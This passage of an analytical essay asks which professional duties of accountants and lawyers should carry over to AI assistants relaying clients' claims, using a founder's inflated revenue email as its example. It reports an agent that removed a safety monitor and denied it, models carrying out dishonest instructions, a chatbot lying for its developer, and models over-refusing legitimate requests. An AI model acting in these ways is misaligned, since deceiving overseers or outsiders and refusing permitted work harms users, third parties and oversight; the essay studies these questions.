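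The first of two serious objections is that the Australian judges usually asked what readers would think, and the investors would attribute every word to the founder. They may not know that an assistant was involved, so they can hardly believe that it endorsed the figure. But if only readers' impressions mattered, a relayer could change a claim as much as it liked, provided nobody noticed its involvement. The judges were dealing with relayers that had passed the claim on essentially unchanged. Readers' impressions are a poor guide to who altered a statement, even though they are a good guide to who appears to stand behind it.

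The other objection is that the founder may have approved the new wording. Under Janus, a founder who reads the draft and decides to send it is the maker of the statement, and the assistant is only the speechwriter. The objection is persuasive if the founder notices that the condition is missing. It is weaker if the founder skims a long email, and it fails if the assistant sends the message without showing it to anyone, because nobody with authority over the claim chose those words.

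An assistant that sends the email itself also looks more like Lorenzo than like a speechwriter. The comparison is imperfect, since Lorenzo's liability depended on his intent to deceive, and it is unclear whether software can intend anything. An assistant that keeps the words "if the renewals come in" avoids the problem.

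## AI assistants: their written rules and their behaviour in tests

Each developer writes rules for its own models, and these are the closest thing AI assistants have to a professional code. They deal mostly with what an assistant owes its user, but some also cover outsiders. Researchers have begun to test whether models act as the professional codes require, though the published examples mostly concern honesty towards the client.

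### OpenAI's rules and who can override them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models to follow a set of rules called the Model Spec. It published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The current version has five main headings: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

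OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Each rule in the Spec has one of five levels of authority, as described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report:

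| Level | Who can override the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in the conversation |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | A company that builds a product on the model |
| User | The user, by an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | The user, even by implication |

A rule's level, which determines who can override it, can matter more to outsiders than its wording. If founders can switch off a rule against misleading investors, the rule doesn't protect investors from founders who do so.

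### Honesty towards outsiders

An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a "Do not lie" section that by default barred the assistant from misleading "the user, developer, or third parties". The assistant could break this rule by knowingly making a false statement or by deliberately withholding information that would significantly change what the user believed.

The second half of that rule mentions only the user. Under that definition, an assistant that saw $1.8 million in the spreadsheet would have been lying by omission if it didn't tell the founder, but not if it didn't tell the investors. Similarly, accountants who compile accounts must raise a problem with the client but need not tell the bank.

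The rule was at user level, so OpenAI, a developer or a user could override it, but only explicitly. A founder who asked for "an upbeat email" would not have given the assistant permission to lie. In OpenAI's main illustration, a company runs a chatbot called Fred on an OpenAI model and wants to hide this from its customers. It instructs Fred to deflect questions about it or say it doesn't know. When a customer asks, Fred replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI marked this answer as compliant, and commented that the model should obey developers "without trying to police the truth". It added that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies, which are the terms for OpenAI's own customers. The model tells the lie even though the company that instructed it may be breaching those terms.

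No profession covered so far allows this. A client cannot permit a lawyer to tell the other side something material that the lawyer knows is false.

However, no user can override OpenAI's root rules, which the company used partly to stop models from behaving in ways that could violate laws. If the founder tells the assistant that revenue is really $1.8 million but that the investors must hear $2.4 million, the founder is probably asking for help with fraud, so the founder's permission should not count. Fred's evasion, by contrast, may be lawful. The override therefore matters most for lies that are legal but still harm someone.

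The October 2026 version describes honesty mainly in terms of the model itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as requiring a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. That requirement plainly covers a false claim to have checked something, like the one in Theodore Proud's letter. It fits the founder's revenue figure less well, because that figure is the founder's claim.

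The value of care fits it better. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now tells its models that their work affects people beyond the user, including those who appear in it and those who use or rely on the result. This clearly includes the investors. Under a new rule, models should also follow the social and professional norms of the setting. An assistant drafting a letter for a chartered accountant could reasonably take these to include the rule against being associated with false information. The founder has no professional code, so the assistant could apply only the ordinary expectation that companies do not misstate their revenue to investors.

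Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules. If honesty towards outsiders is still a user-level rule, a founder can override it, within the law.

OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects, which protects outsiders, from root level in the version of August 2026 down to user level. Under the new version, a model needs explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The user gives that permission, and in the founder's email the user is the person who gains from the harm. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an argument that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. In any case, misleading the investors would hardly be a side effect,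 since the email's purpose is to persuade them.

### Drafting the founder's email

OpenAI's rules give more guidance on what the assistant should do before it writes. Under the 2025 version, instructions that the assistant suspected were mistaken did not apply. The assistant was to fill gaps from the context and from trusted sources, such as a search of the user's files, and to ask the user only if it was still unsure. It had to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a question.

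The founder's files create the doubt instead of settling it. A wrong revenue figure could also do serious damage once investors have it, and the founder could answer a question in a few seconds, so the assistant should ask. But this was a guideline, the weakest level, and a founder in a hurry could waive it by writing "no questions, just draft it", whereas a tax preparer's client cannot waive the preparer's duty to inquire.

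In the 2025 version, OpenAI also said that when a model asks the user to approve a sensitive or irreversible step, it should state what information will be sent, who will receive it and whether anything about the request looks unusual. OpenAI listed sending an email as an example of an action that is hard to reverse. A model that put the $2.4 million beside the spreadsheet's $1.8 million in its confirmation message would be doing most of what accountants do when they read for contradictions.

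The new version is clearer about the limits of the assistant's role. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI uses the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, the assistant should tell the founder about the $1.8 million but not quietly put it in the email.

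If the founder reads the warning and still wants $2.4 million, an accountant would have to refuse unless the founder had a good explanation. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's general position as warning people about a bad decision and then letting them make it. This is a good rule for an angry email, because most of the harm falls on the sender, but it is much weaker when the harm falls on investors who were never asked.

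Two other parts of the new version bear on drafting. When a model uses conversations, memories and documents as context, OpenAI asks it to distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. An assistant that did this carefully would not turn "about 2.4 if the renewals come in" into an announcement of $2.4 million. OpenAI also tells models not to get round a restriction by delegating the task, so an assistant that is not allowed to send a message should not pass it to another AI agent to send.

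The other part protects the user's secrets. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. The user has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation, and the model must leave it out. Accountants and lawyers would recognise this as a duty of confidentiality. The case is easy because the colleagues lose nothing by not knowing. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. In a harder example, the private information would be the founder's real revenue.

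### When a secret and the truth conflict

Professionals who cannot reveal a secret normally stay silent. In 2025 OpenAI went further. For information that a model must protect, it ranked the possible responses from best to worst:

1. giving a good answer;
2. refusing to answer;
3. lying by omission;
4. lying outright;
5. revealing the confidential information.

In OpenAI's example, the model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". A user tries to extract the instruction and finally demands a yes or no answer on whether the model has recently seen the phrase "Never use the word". The compliant answer is "NO", which OpenAI labelled a lie.

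OpenAI gave the technical reason that even a refusal can reveal information. A determined user could guess a secret one word at a time and treat each refusal as a yes. OpenAI allowed such lies only to protect dangerous information or instructions explicitly marked as confidential, and thought the situation would arise very rarely in normal use.

The reason does not apply when an investor writes back to ask whether the revenue figure is right. An assistant answering the founder's email can decline to discuss the accounts or refer the question to the founder. Neither reply reveals the true figure. Some investors may draw conclusions from a refusal, but accountants who resign without explanation accept the same risk.

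### Why OpenAI lets users decide

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company wants models to follow a chain of command and not to pursue the good of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

This argument has some force. People often have good reasons to ask for false statements, such as when they are writing a novel or planning a surprise party, and a model that always refused would be unhelpful. The 2025 version included an example of a user who wanted invented government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI let the model supply them, because a statement is not a lie if the user has no reasonable expectation that it is true.

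But the satire example depends on what the *user* expects. When the model writes for somebody else, it makes more sense to ask what that reader expects. Investors take a revenue figure literally, whereas readers of satire don't expect its statistics to be true. The ABA already applies a similar test to lawyers who bluff about a client's lowest price. Lawyers have worked for decades under a rule against stating known falsehoods to people who reasonably expect the truth, and OpenAI could adopt one without having to settle many moral questions.

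Doubtful claims are harder for the assistant to judge. The founder may know that the spreadsheet is out of date, or that it leaves out a large contract signed yesterday. An assistant that refused to write $2.4 million would often be wrong about the facts. That is a good reason to ask the founder first, but it does not justify writing a figure the founder has admitted is false.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

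Anthropic, which makes Claude, published Claude's constitution in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as rules of action and contrasts it with the constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution asks Claude to behave as a highly ethical and conscientious professional would, and one of its examples is not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. This example is closer to the accountants' rule on association than anything in OpenAI's 2025 text, because it specifically concerns outsiders. It would clearly cover passing on a figure the founder has admitted is false. It is less clear whether passing on a figure that merely looks doubtful counts as deceiving anyone.

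In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft rulebook for its own models, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as Constantin mentions. According to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", the draft places human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only finish by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans a revised version to guide its model development from 2027.

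Microsoft's priority would suit an assistant that passes on a client's claims well, because an accountant who resigns from a compilation also leaves the job unfinished when the rules forbid completing it. But how much it protected investors would depend on whether the rules prohibited misleading them. Human control alone doesn't protect investors, because the founder is the human controlling the email.

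### Guidance for lawyers who use AI

Professional bodies have begun to tell their members how to use these assistants. The State Bar of California has issued guidance on agentic tools, which carry out several steps of a task themselves, and has proposed changes to its rules. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has addressed the misuse of AI. Both bodies are concerned mostly with lawyers citing court cases that an AI system has made up.

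A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, and can compare the draft with the client's instructions to find any other claim the assistant has added or made stronger. Neither check would catch the restaurant owner's false claim of a six-week closure, because the assistant would have copied it correctly.

Assistants also complicate the question of what a lawyer knows. Suppose the owner uploads 400 documents, including sales records showing that she reopened after four weeks. The assistant reads them all, but the lawyer reads only its summary, which leaves out the sales. A breach of Model Rule 4.1 requires actual knowledge, so the lawyer has probably not committed one. Before such tools existed, the lawyer or a colleague had to read the file to summarise it, and might have noticed the sales in week five. An assistant that does not report contradictions could leave lawyers knowing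 less about their own files than before.

### Testing models against professional codes

*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) is the most relevant test of honesty in professional settings. It examines whether models apply honesty, autonomy and confidentiality differently in medicine, law, finance and national security, as the professions do, and whether they stay consistent when the professional rule has not changed.

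The researchers started with 45 documents and kept 24, including the ABA's Model Rules, the CFA Institute's standards and the ethics codes of the IESBA and ICAEW. From these they recorded how each profession applies each value, to whom it owes the duty and when there are exceptions. They then wrote 107 scenarios and put each one to 12 models ten times. A panel of three AI models judged whether the recommended action matched the professional rule. A match scored 1, a hedged answer 0.5 and a mismatch 0.

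The models scored 95.9% on average. On honesty they scored 99.4% in finance and 99.1% in law.

The panel also recorded the models' reasons. For example, a model might tell a client the truth because a solicitor has a duty of candour, or because honesty is good. The right professional framework was used in 46.1% of answers, while 42.1% appealed to a general principle and 10.7% to ordinary moral intuition. The share using the right professional framework ranged from 25.6% for Gemma 2 27B, an older Google model, to 76.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a newer one.

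Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer. Reasons still matter, because a general principle that gives the right answer in an easy case can give the wrong one in a hard case. "Always be honest" works when a client asks a direct question. But it might lead the accountant who distrusts the joinery's timber figure to call the bank, which the duty of confidentiality normally forbids.

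### What the honesty scenarios cover

These scores give little information about relayed claims. Law and finance had only five honesty scenarios each. Each scenario was run ten times on 12 models, so the 600 answers for each profession cover only five situations.

The published examples also test candour towards the client. In one, a client asks a solicitor about the chances of winning at trial, and the honest answer is worse than the client hopes. In another, a client asks a financial adviser whether retirement at 60 is still realistic. Neither client asks the professional to tell a third party anything.

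Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi recorded professional duties to outsiders when they analysed the codes. They describe honesty in finance as giving accurate information to markets and counterparties, more than as telling the truth to one person. They note that lawyers who would be assisting a crime or fraud by continuing must first withdraw, rather than disclose. But all ten honesty scenarios in law and finance test the ordinary rule rather than an exception.

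Some of the autonomy scenarios may be closer to the founder's email. In the paper, "professional autonomy" means independence from pressure by a client or employer, which an accountant needs when a client insists on a false figure. Models scored 96.7% on autonomy in finance and 96.4% in law, but those scores also cover scenarios about a client's freedom to make their own choices, so they don't show how well the models resisted pressure.

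The format also makes the task easier, because each scenario presents a dilemma and the model only has to choose a response. The founder asks for an email without mentioning a problem, and the assistant has to find it in a spreadsheet. A model could correctly describe what an accountant should do about a conflict and still fail to detect one.

### Small stakes and large ones

In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi varied one feature at a time across 144 scenarios. Models scored 89.1% when the scenario named the profession and 88.1% when they had to work it out. Whether the model made the decision or only advised on it also made little difference.

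The stakes had a larger effect. Models scored 93.7% when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low, although the researchers had kept the professional duty the same in both versions. The gap came from large failures in particular combinations of model, profession and value. Of the 144 combinations, 43 had a gap of more than 20 points in one direction or the other.

The clearest pattern was in medicine, where the models disclosed more as the matter became more serious. Several reliably told patients about something serious but often failed to mention something minor, even though the doctor's duty of candour covered both. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, scored 100% when the matter was serious and 8.8% when it was minor. For medical confidentiality, the effect on scores reversed, and 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B dropped from 92.5% at low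 stakes to 30.0% at high stakes because it revealed information that it should have kept secret.

The models seem to have applied a test of seriousness where the medical codes have none, and to have broken confidences over matters that fell short of the professional threshold. An accountant might find part of this reasonable, since an accountant's duties also depend on materiality. But an assistant that behaved the same way might miss modest errors in a client's letter and report a large one to the wrong person.

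### How far to trust the scores

The three judges were AI models that were also among the 12 tested. They did not know which model had written each answer. The average score for actions ranged from 93.1% to 96.8%, depending on the judge. The judges disagreed much more about reasons. Command A found the right professional framework in 28.9% of answers, while the other two found it in about half. All three put the same models first and last, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

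One result depended on the judges. When the task was to protect an institution's classified information, the panel scored models at 88.2% at high stakes and 9.9% at low stakes, but the scores from one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no difference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi sensibly treat this result as an illustration rather than a finding.

No doctor, lawyer or financial professional checked the scenarios or the analysis of the codes. The researchers used AI to help write the scenarios and reviewed them themselves. Several of the models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, were already about two years old. The strongest current models might do better, though newer and larger models did not consistently beat older and smaller ones in this test.

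### Models that carry out dishonest instructions

A test of relayed claims needs an outsider who can be misled. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes such a test, based on a game in which people earn more by reporting higher die rolls. Participants left the reporting to an agent, so the participant was the principal, the agent was the relayer and the researchers who paid for the reports were the outsiders.

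In some versions of the experiment, participants set a machine's goal on a scale between accuracy and profit. More of them cheated when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to misreport. In other versions, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to both human agents and large language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings in the models' prompts reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

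The first result is a warning about vague requests. A founder may well type "make the numbers look as strong as possible" without ever typing "lie to the investors". OpenAI's 2025 rule that only an explicit instruction could override honesty was a reasonable answer to that, provided the model followed it. The second result concerns knowing dishonesty, because the agent could see the true roll. It suggests that people who pass on a company's figures, such as a bookkeeper who refuses to send a false one, provide some protection that an obedient assistant would remove.

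Both results call for some caution because the stakes were small, the loss fell on a research budget, and developers have since replaced the models in the study. Unlike a die roll, the founder's spreadsheet also leaves room for doubt about the truth.

### The cost of refusing too often

Developers could reduce dishonest relaying by making assistants refuse more requests, but honest users would be worse off. *PrincipalBench*, published in June 2026, measured how well 13 models serve the interests of the person they act for. Nine of them had a harm rate of about 20% or less. Three had a rate of 53.6% or more, mainly because they refused legitimate requests.

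The test measures loyalty, not honesty, so a model could score well by passing on a user's false claims without complaint. One of its authors also works for a vendor, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, the result shows how a model can fail its users without being dishonest. If an assistant refused to write to investors whenever two figures differed, founders who had the correct figure but an out-of-date spreadsheet would soon stop using it, or stop giving it access to the spreadsheet.

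A more direct test of relaying claims would therefore have to count both kinds of error. Researchers could give models an ordinary request to draft a message, along with a folder of documents. In half the cases a document would contradict the user's claim on a material point, and in the other half all the documents would agree with it. Researchers would first measure how often the model mentions a contradiction and how often it raises a false alarm. Where there is a contradiction, the simulated user could then give a good explanation, insist without giving one, or admit that the claim is false.

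The researchers would also need to read the final drafts. A model might warn the user properly and then write "we can confirm" in the message, or drop a condition the user had included. Scoring only the conversation with the user would miss these errors in the message, which is what the investors read.

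## Which duties carry over to AI assistants

A tester has to know what an assistant should have done before marking its messages right or wrong, and the professions do not agree on that. This table gives only the main rule for each of the six cases.

| Case | What triggers a duty | What they must read | What outsiders learn | When they must stop | Whom they may warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor (Britain) | Unaudited material in the annual report | The whole annual report, against the accounts and what the audit revealed | That the auditor gives no assurance on it, and any uncorrected error | No fixed point, but may withdraw if the directors' integrity is in doubt | The board, then shareholders |
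| Compiling accountant (international standard) | Information that proves incomplete, inaccurate or unsatisfactory | The finished accounts, against what they know of the business | That the figures are management's and the accountant did not have to verify them | The client won't correct misleading accounts | Management and the board |
| Tax preparer (US) | Information that appears incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete | What the client supplies, against what they already know | Usually nothing | They know an item is false or, for some credits, still doubt it | The client |
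| Lawyer writing to the other side (US) | Knowing that a claim is false, or a high probability of fraud | Nothing in particular, outside court | Usually nothing | They know the claim is false | The client, and others if confidentiality rules allow |
| Law firm whose client used its work for fraud (US) | Learning of the fraud | What it already knows, with inquiries if more fraud is highly probable | In a noisy withdrawal, not to rely on an earlier document | Continuing would assist a fraud | The company's board and, in many states, the victims |
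| Banker (US) or estate agent (Australia) | Knowing that a claim is false, or appearing to adopt it | Nothing in particular | Whose claim it is, if the relayer wants to count as a conduit | They know the claim is false | No special rule |

None of these professionals has a general duty to verify what the client tells them, though a lawyer filing a document in court comes close. All of them risk liability or discipline if they pass on a material claim they know is false, or say they checked something when they didn't.

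The professions differ on when to ask questions. A tax preparer must ask as soon as a figure appears wrong, while a lawyer writing a letter can often wait until fraud is highly probable. The professions differ even more on what to tell outsiders. An auditor can publicly disclose an error that the board refuses to fix, but an accountant who resigns from a compilation tells only the client why.

Which duties carry over depends largely on whom the work is for. Auditors write their reports for shareholders, so keeping quiet about an error would defeat the purpose. Clients hire lawyers and tax preparers to deal with outsiders on their behalf, and would tell them less if they expected outsiders to hear it. An AI assistant is closer to the lawyer and the tax preparer, because the founder gave it the spreadsheet so that it could write an email. That is a reason for it to keep the founder's secrets,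 but it doesn't excuse the assistant from reading the spreadsheet.

### Tool, agent or gatekeeper

People who regard an assistant as a tool want its user to answer for what it writes. English law comes close to this. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm from AI. As Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises it, AI has no legal personality, so a person or company must bear any liability. They may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if they adopted it or presented the chatbot as speaking for them. For deceit, the user or developer must also have intended the output to be false, or been reckless about its truth, and have intended someone to believe it. A founder who knowingly sends investors a false figure could meet that test. The developer would usually not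 be liable for such misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

The 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page, and the model that writes it is not shown the page. The model would have to refuse to write all emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

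The investor email is different because the assistant has the evidence open in a file. Missing context is a good reason not to make assistants guess at users' motives, but it doesn't justify ignoring a contradiction between two figures they can see. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it.

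Calling the assistant software also doesn't settle how to design it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) call AI agents "fundamentally software" and oppose applying agency law to them directly. Instead, they use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and argue that engineers can sometimes control software more firmly than the law can discipline a human agent.

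Others think that an assistant doing professional work should have a professional's authority to refuse. *Springdrift* (2026), a paper on a system for running long-lived AI agents, calls such an assistant an "Artificial Retainer" and compares it to a guide dog that won't lead its handler into traffic. In law or accounting, the assistant would refuse to file a fraudulent document. The comparison is limited because a guide dog protects its handler, whereas the founder's email endangers someone else.

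O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would protect outsiders by imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. They argue that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law, above all in high-stakes settings such as government, and call agents without that limit "AI henchmen". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes their argument that agency law assumes human agents have their own duty to obey the law. That duty helps stop principals from profiting by pushing harm onto others. On this reasoning, a founder who replaces a bookkeeper with software should not become freer to mislead investors.

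Recent work on fiduciary duty, the duty to act in another person's interest, is mostly about protecting users. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would hold conversational assistants to the loyalty people expect from a lawyer or doctor. If a tool can't have duties, Erickson argues, they fall on the companies that design and deploy it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, also places the duties on the developer, who controls how the assistant behaves and owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Both accounts offer investors little protection, though Erickson would let an assistant refuse illegal or highly unethical acts and thinks it may matter whether the harm falls on other people.

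*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, has a similar gap. It turns five duties from agency law into events that researchers can check. It defines candour as making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf, but its candour score counts offers the agent misreports *to* the principal. Its main measure of success also does not require candour, so an agent could apparently succeed while lying to the other side.

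The third view treats the assistant as a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as a fraudster's accountant. An assistant that writes the email is well placed to prevent the harm. One proposal, discussed in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), would have gatekeepers report suspicions about their clients to a regulator, with a threshold low enough that they could not avoid reporting by taking a "head-in-the-sand" approach. If the proposal were applied to AI assistants, a founder's own software would report the founder to the regulator.

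Parts of all three views are compatible. The law can hold the user and the developer responsible, while the developer builds the assistant to follow some professional duties. An assistant that refuses to help with a fraud is already a limited gatekeeper. Reporting its user goes much further and does much more harm when the assistant is wrong.

### What software lacks

Professional duties come with institutions to enforce them. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) lists protections for a lawyer's clients, including admission tests, duties of loyalty and confidentiality, malpractice liability and a disciplinary system that can suspend a licence. Software has none of these, and Lawfare points out that AI agents also have no innate fear of punishment. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on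 agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

Outsiders also have little way of knowing which rules an assistant follows. According to an index of 30 agent products cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), fewer than 20% of developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report external safety evaluations.

This weakens some duties more than others. A lawyer deciding whether to expose a client's fraud faces a difficult judgment and can lose a licence for getting it wrong. Comparing two revenue figures takes much less judgment, and developers can test an assistant on thousands of examples before release, so they don't need the threat of a penalty to make it do the comparison. The fee also matters less, because it mainly limits how much work a client can expect, and an assistant can read a spreadsheet in seconds.

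### Reading the draft against the files

Auditors and compiling accountants read for contradictions because they already have the material and can easily catch errors they would otherwise let through. This reason applies fully to software. According to Enyo Law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that an auditor could be negligent for not using AI to look for anomalies among a very large number of similar transactions. It would be odd to expect that of an auditor's software but let a founder's assistant ignore a contradiction in a single open spreadsheet.

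The main drawback is the loss of privacy. An assistant that searched the founder's bank statements and private messages for contradictions would be carrying out an investigation nobody asked for. Professionals have no duty to go looking for evidence when they read, and an assistant shouldn't have one either. It should use the conversation, the files the user supplied and anything it opened for the task. It will miss some errors as a result, as auditors do.

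The assistant also has to compare the draft with the user's own words. If the founder typed "about 2.4 if the renewals come in", the final message should keep the condition. With those limits, this duty should carry over for every material claim in a message to an outsider.

### Asking about a conflict

A professional may rely in good faith on what a client says until something suggests that the client is wrong. The tax preparer's version of this rule suits an AI assistant best because it depends on how the information would look to a reasonable preparer, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the software itself suspects anything.

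The obvious drawback of questioning claims is false alarms. Suppose an assistant handles a million business emails, and 1% of them contain a materially false claim. It notices 90% of the false claims but also questions 5% of the accurate emails. It would ask 9,000 useful questions and 49,500 unnecessary ones, so about 85% of its questions would go to people whose emails were accurate. These numbers are invented, but any fairly rare error produces a similar pattern. Incomplete files make false alarms more common, since a folder often contains last month's spreadsheet but not this month's contract.

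Most people will put up with a quick unnecessary question, but not one in every email. The assistant should therefore ask only about material conflicts, and put them all in one message. Developers also need to measure false alarms, because a model that misreads annual contracts could question thousands of founders at once, while an accountant who makes the same mistake will bother only a few clients.

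The wording matters too. A tax preparer who explains the rule before asking may teach a dishonest client what to answer, and an assistant that asks "Is the spreadsheet out of date?" suggests an excuse. A better question gives both figures and leaves the explanation to the founder:

> The email gives annual recurring revenue as $2.4 million. The subscriptions sheet shows $150,000 a month, which comes to $1.8 million a year. Which figure is right, and what explains the difference?

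The assistant should accept a plausible, specific answer without demanding proof. A careful liar will deceive it, just as they would deceive an accountant who compiles financial statements. The duty to ask is still useful because it can catch honest mistakes, which the user can easily fix before the email goes out.

### Showing whose claim it is

An accountant's report on compiled accounts makes clear that the figures come from management, and an estate agent can be a conduit only if readers can see that the claim is someone else's. Riedl and Desai explain a related rule in agency law. If an agent discloses the principal, the deal binds the principal and the outsider but not the agent. If the agent hides the principal, the outsider can treat the agent as the party to the deal and sue it. That remedy is of little use against software, which is a reason to prevent confusion about whom an AI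 assistant is acting for.

An email sent from the founder's account and signed by the founder already shows whose claim it is, so adding "the founder states that" would look strange. The assistant must attribute claims when it writes under its own name, for example when it answers investors' questions from an account named "investor relations assistant". It should then write "The company reports annual recurring revenue of $2.4 million" and name the person who can answer questions about the figure.

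Telling investors that an AI wrote the email is a separate matter, because an investor who reads "written with the help of AI" at the foot of an email still doesn't know where the revenue figure came from or whether anyone checked it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that someone who receives an email from an AI agent may not know it, and that European law contains duties to disclose AI interaction.

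A standard disclaimer on every message would help little. The shareholders in 1136 Tenants missed a disclaimer from their own accountants, and people who saw the same line on every message would soon stop reading it. The assistant should instead attribute a claim when its source would otherwise be unclear, and state what it did not check when the reader might reasonably think it had.

### Claims of having checked

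Theodore Proud's letter harmed the lender by giving it a reason not to search the records. An assistant that writes "I have verified these figures" can likewise give investors a reason not to check the figures themselves. Investors may know that software reads quickly and assume the assistant read everything.

The duty not to call something verified when it wasn't doesn't depend on holding a licence. An assistant can meet it without knowing whether a founder's figure is right, because the claim is about the assistant's own work. Deleting a false "verified" takes no longer than writing it, and an honest user loses only some undeserved credibility.

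Vague words such as "confirmed", "reviewed" and "reconciled" are the difficult cases, because they suggest checking without describing it. If the assistant compared the figure with something, it should describe the comparison, as in "This figure matches the subscriptions sheet dated 30 November." If the founder wants to write "our accountant has checked this", that is the founder's claim about the accountant's work, and the assistant can relay it unless something in the files contradicts it.

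*Acting with AI* (2026) extends the idea to uncertainty. In its account of how the law might treat AI agents, an agent that conceals its uncertainty commits the functional equivalent of negligent misrepresentation. That seems right for the assistant's own conclusions, but an assistant doesn't have to disclose every doubt it has about the founder's conclusions.

This duty should carry over without exceptions, and no user or developer should be able to switch it off.

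### Refusing a known falsehood

The professionals in these cases must stop when they know that a material claim is false, except for the auditor, who can publish the error instead. They must stop partly to protect their profession's reputation, but software has no profession to protect. They must also stop because they would be helping to deceive someone, and this reason applies equally to an assistant that writes or sends the email. Riedl and Desai write that a principal's authority "never supersedes the law".

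The hard part is deciding when an AI assistant should count as knowing that a claim is false. The clearest case is an admission, as when the founder writes that revenue is really $1.8 million. A conflicting spreadsheet isn't enough, because the spreadsheet may be wrong. If developers limited refusals to admissions and similarly plain evidence, assistants would seldom refuse honest users. The duty also shouldn't cover statements that the reader doesn't expect to be literally true, such as fiction or a negotiator's "final" offer.

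If an assistant refuses, the founder can open another in seconds and not mention the true figure. Clients can change accountants too, but it takes longer, and the new accountant may ask why the old one left. This is a serious objection to expecting much from refusals, which will stop few determined liars. But the die-roll experiments suggested that people who cheat through a machine often prefer to leave the details vague. A refusal makes the founder either state the lie outright or type it personally, and some will decide not to lie.

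The duty should cover drafting as well as sending. A lawyer can't draft a contract containing a statement the client has admitted is false, even if the client is the one who signs it. An assistant should likewise refuse to write such a statement and offer a true one instead.

### Explaining the refusal

An accountant who withdraws from a compilation has to explain why to management and the board, so that an honest client can fix the problem. Singer Hutner hid its reason for leaving OPM, and the next law firm closed more fraudulent loans for OPM.

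An assistant can explain its reasons to the user without breaching confidence, because the information is the user's own. The explanation also lets an honest user see whether the assistant has misunderstood. *Springdrift* gives an agent authority to refuse only if it can state its reasons and people can audit them. But an explanation also tells a dishonest founder which file exposed the deception, and the founder can leave that file out next time. Keeping the reason secret would not help much, because most people would guess it.

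The assistant must never refuse covertly, whether by pretending that the email failed to send, replacing $2.4 million with $1.8 million without mentioning it, or deliberately writing a weak draft. Each of these would deceive the user, and the last two would also present the assistant's judgment as the founder's.

Inside a company, the user may be cheating the employer that provides the assistant, much as Jerome Riker cheated the apartment cooperative he managed. An employer could reasonably set up a channel for its assistant to report serious conflicts to someone such as the finance director, provided that employees know about it beforehand. Without such a channel, the assistant should explain itself to the user and not report the conflict to anyone else.

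### Warning outsiders

Auditors can disclose an error publicly, and in many states lawyers may reveal a client's fraud to prevent a serious loss. The duty to disclose helps outsiders most when the client is dishonest, because every other duty involves only the client.

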